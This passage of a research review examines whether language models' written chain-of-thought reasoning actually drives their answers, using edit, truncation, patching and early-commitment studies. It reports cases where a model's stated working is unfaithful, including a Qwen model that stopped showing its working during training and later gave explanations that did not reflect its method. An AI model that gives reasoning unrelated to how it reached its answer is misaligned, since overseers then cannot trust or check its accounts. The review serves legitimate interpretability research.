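A simpler test is to alter a number in the written working and let the model continue. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had fine-tuned to write out long multiplication. In 8493 × 7, the units column gives 21, so the model carries a 2. When they changed the 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is the result the altered carry implies.

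Some edits had no such effect, most often because the model took a shortcut on an easy step. In one case, the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000 digit by digit, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still copied 7967 as the result. The model can therefore use some of the values it writes in a solution and ignore others.

The format of the solution can also distort the results of an editing test. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted parts of complete solutions, gave them to models, and asked for the answer. Corrupting the last third reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the answer sentence, the same corruption reduced accuracy by only 4 points, so the first test had mostly measured whether the model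 copied the stated answer.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer sentence separately. Qwen2.5-3B scored 95% when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer sentence was right, and 40% when the reasoning was correct but the answer sentence was wrong. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 94% even with a wrong answer sentence. These solutions came from the benchmark, and a model may respond differently to reasoning it wrote itself.

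Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching on puzzles that require looking up two to six facts in a row. Editing a step in Qwen3-4B's working changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Patching the hidden states for the same step, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. The gap was 20 percentage points on two-step puzzles and 7 on six-step ones.

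They conclude that text edits exaggerate how much a model depends on its written steps, especially on easy problems. An edit may make the model follow a line it would otherwise have little need for. But the limits of patching could explain part of the gap, because even patching the original fact in the question changed the answer only 83% of the time.

### Neurons that favour arithmetic words

Rai and Yao studied neurons in Llama2-7B to explain why accuracy falls when exemplars lack equations or text. They searched for neurons that promote tokens related to arithmetic, used GPT-4 to judge the candidates, and found 113. Of these, 65 promote connecting words such as "then" and "therefore", and 18 promote addition words and signs. Adding random noise to all 113 reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 16.8% to 4.5%. Adding it to the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced it to 11.4%, so accuracy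 depends more on these 113 neurons than on most others.

They then counted how often the neurons were active while the model read different exemplars. In the last row of the table, a name replaces each result, as in "21 − 15 = Dawson".

| Exemplars | All activations | Connecting words | Addition | Average strength | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 1,119 | 226 | 599 | 2.51 | 16.8 |
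| No equations | 842 | 207 | 449 | 2.29 | 12.6 |
| No text | 783 | 85 | 450 | 2.62 | 13.4 |
| Names as results | 1,087 | 240 | 543 | 2.50 | 7.6 |

Removing the equations mostly reduced activity in the arithmetic neurons. Removing the text had its largest proportional effect on the neurons for connecting words, though it also reduced activity in the addition neurons. Rai and Yao argue that equations and text each activate neurons the model needs for reasoning, so accuracy falls when either is missing.

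The counts support this only modestly. They are totals over the whole prompt, and exemplars without text are much shorter, so the neurons have fewer tokens to activate on. Average strength rose slightly when the text was missing. The last row is a bigger problem, because accuracy fell by more than half while activity hardly changed. Rai and Yao conclude that activity in these neurons is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient.

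It is also unclear how far the result extends. In Llama3-8B, adding a little noise to 10 or 20 random neurons reduced accuracy from 45% to below 2%, so the test can't single out the arithmetic neurons in that model. Rai and Yao acknowledge that text full of arithmetic words could activate these neurons without any real reasoning. The study offers a possible reason certain exemplars help, but it doesn't test whether an answer depends on the steps before it.

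### Answers that are fixed early

Other studies cut the working short and ask for the answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on a 175-billion-parameter model. The working changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA's algebra problems, but in fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of those sets, the model scored 96% with or without working.

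The researchers also inserted mistakes. In one AQuA problem, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all people own at least four. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

The same study varied the difficulty by using sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without working, and each model did so more often on easier sums. This suggests that faithfulness depends on how much the model needs the working. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a more recent paper, reports the same tendency from two studies published in 2025.

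Reasoning models can reach their final answer long before they stop writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted three such models after each sentence of their working on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They left out every problem that a model could solve without written working. In most of the remaining cases, a single sentence moved the model from low confidence to its final answer. A Gemma model usually reached this point after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

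The steps before that point affected the answer much more than those after it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's earlier steps, by at most 5 each, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers in the later steps. With half the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for the earlier steps and 72% for the later ones, so enough errors in the later steps can still change a model's answer.

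A model whose answer becomes fixed halfway through its written reasoning may have used the first half to calculate the answer and the rest to check it, so the timing isn't evidence that the first half was unnecessary. The evidence is stronger when the answer is available almost from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such early answers mainly on easy recall questions. Stopping when a probe detected that DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B had settled on an answer could save up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, but only up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy.

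### Premature confidence

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, link flawed reasoning to early commitment to an answer. They cut each piece of working at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and sampled several answers at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. If confidence didn't rise steadily over the working, they classified it as premature. Another model, o3-mini, then searched the working for logical flaws.

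On everyday-knowledge questions, prematurely confident working had 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The relative differences were smaller on the other three sets: 5.84 against 4.36 on legal reasoning, 2.78 against 2.50 on graduate science, and 1.14 against 1.05 on multi-step stories. Premature confidence is therefore strongly linked to flaws on only one of the four sets, and none of them tests arithmetic.

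One study tested arithmetic with Countdown, a number game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by writing (467 + 524) − 55. During training on the game, some versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped showing their working and gave only the final equation. When told to explain its thinking, one of these versions solved 59 of 100 problems, and o3-mini found 169 flaws in its explanations. A version that had kept showing its working solved 98, with 2 flaws.

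A model can thus write a neat equation without writing out any reasoning, and asking it for an explanation doesn't necessarily reveal the method that produced the equation. In Countdown, though, the equation is the answer, whereas a model that writes the equation first in a word problem still has to evaluate it.

Gai and colleagues classified 55 of the 100 forced explanations as prematurely confident, but that figure is hard to interpret because the Countdown tests measured agreement with the correct answer instead of with the model's own answer. By that measure, agreement stays flat both when a model is right from the start and when it is wrong throughout. The forced explanations led to 41 wrong answers, so many of the 55 may be cases where the model simply failed to solve the problem.

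The same weakness affects their finding that training on harder Countdown problems leads to more premature confidence. Their formula scores an answer zero if it is wrong at every checkpoint or right at every checkpoint, so a model that fails most problems will score close to zero even if it never commits early.

Their training experiment is better evidence that committing early is harmful. They rewarded the model for reaching the correct answer gradually, which raised accuracy on hard Countdown problems from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of that gain came from a reward for partial progress on failed attempts. When they removed this reward and only penalized early confidence on correct answers, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

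### Easy problems and hard ones

Most of these results make sense if the value of written working depends on what a model can do without it. A model that can add 36 and 59 in a single pass may get no help from a line that breaks the sum into tens and units, but it needs the partial products to multiply two five-digit numbers. In the pump problem, a small model could need the line "t = 90/60 = 1.5" even if a large one does not.

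Larger models can do more in a single pass, so their written working on a fixed set of problems should tend to be less faithful. Gai and colleagues found this tendency in three sizes of Qwen3 on chemistry questions, before doing any training of their own. Larger models were more often confident in an answer early in their working, even when the researchers counted only correct answers.

However, if a problem is too hard for a model even with written steps, the steps may not guide its answer. In the lookup puzzles, patching one of Qwen3-1.7B's steps changed the answer as predicted 68% of the time on two-step puzzles but only 30% on six-step ones. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Written steps are probably most faithful on problems that a model can solve only with them.

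### Is symbolic working more faithful than prose?

No published study seems to have compared the faithfulness of symbolic and prose reasoning on the same problems. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) comes close, comparing reasoning translated from code with reasoning written in ordinary language. It finds similar accuracy for both, but accuracy measures how useful the reasoning is, not whether the model's own answer depends on it.

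Some experiments suggest that the words in a model's working matter little to its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols from the multiplication working they used for training, and the model did about as well as it had with the words, or slightly better. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the working and found almost no change in accuracy, so the exact phrasing wasn't carrying hidden information. Neither result extends easily to word problems where the prose helps the model choose an equation.

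One of Garcia's tests used 60 artificial problems with working that resembles Chunked Symbolism. The early steps store quantities in named variables, and the last steps don't restate the answer. Corrupting the first third of the working reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%. Corrupting the last third reduced it to 70%, which could be due to chance. The answers clearly depended on the values in the early steps, but Garcia didn't test the same problems in prose, so this dependence may not be due to the notation.

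Formula-style working omits sentences that restate the question or announce the next step, so a larger share of what remains should affect the answer. But compressing it too far moves calculation back into the hidden states, as seemed to happen in Kudo and colleagues' probing experiments when they shortened the working to bare results. An equation also doesn't explain why the model chose it. "V = 2.5 × 1.5" shows that the model multiplied, but not whether it understood the flow rate or matched a familiar template. Prose might give a reason, but it may not be the model's actual reason.

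The order of the reasoning steps may also matter. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) ranks different valid orders of the same steps by faithfulness. The order in which two Qwen3 models naturally wrote them was only about average.

A direct comparison would give one model the same problems in both formats and make the same change to each. In the pump problem, the experimenter could change 1.5 minutes to 2.5 in both the equation and the sentence, then check whether the model answers 6.25 litres. The experimenter would have to cut off both versions before the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it. They would also have to read the continuations, because a model that corrects the wrong number has used the working, even though its answer stays the same.
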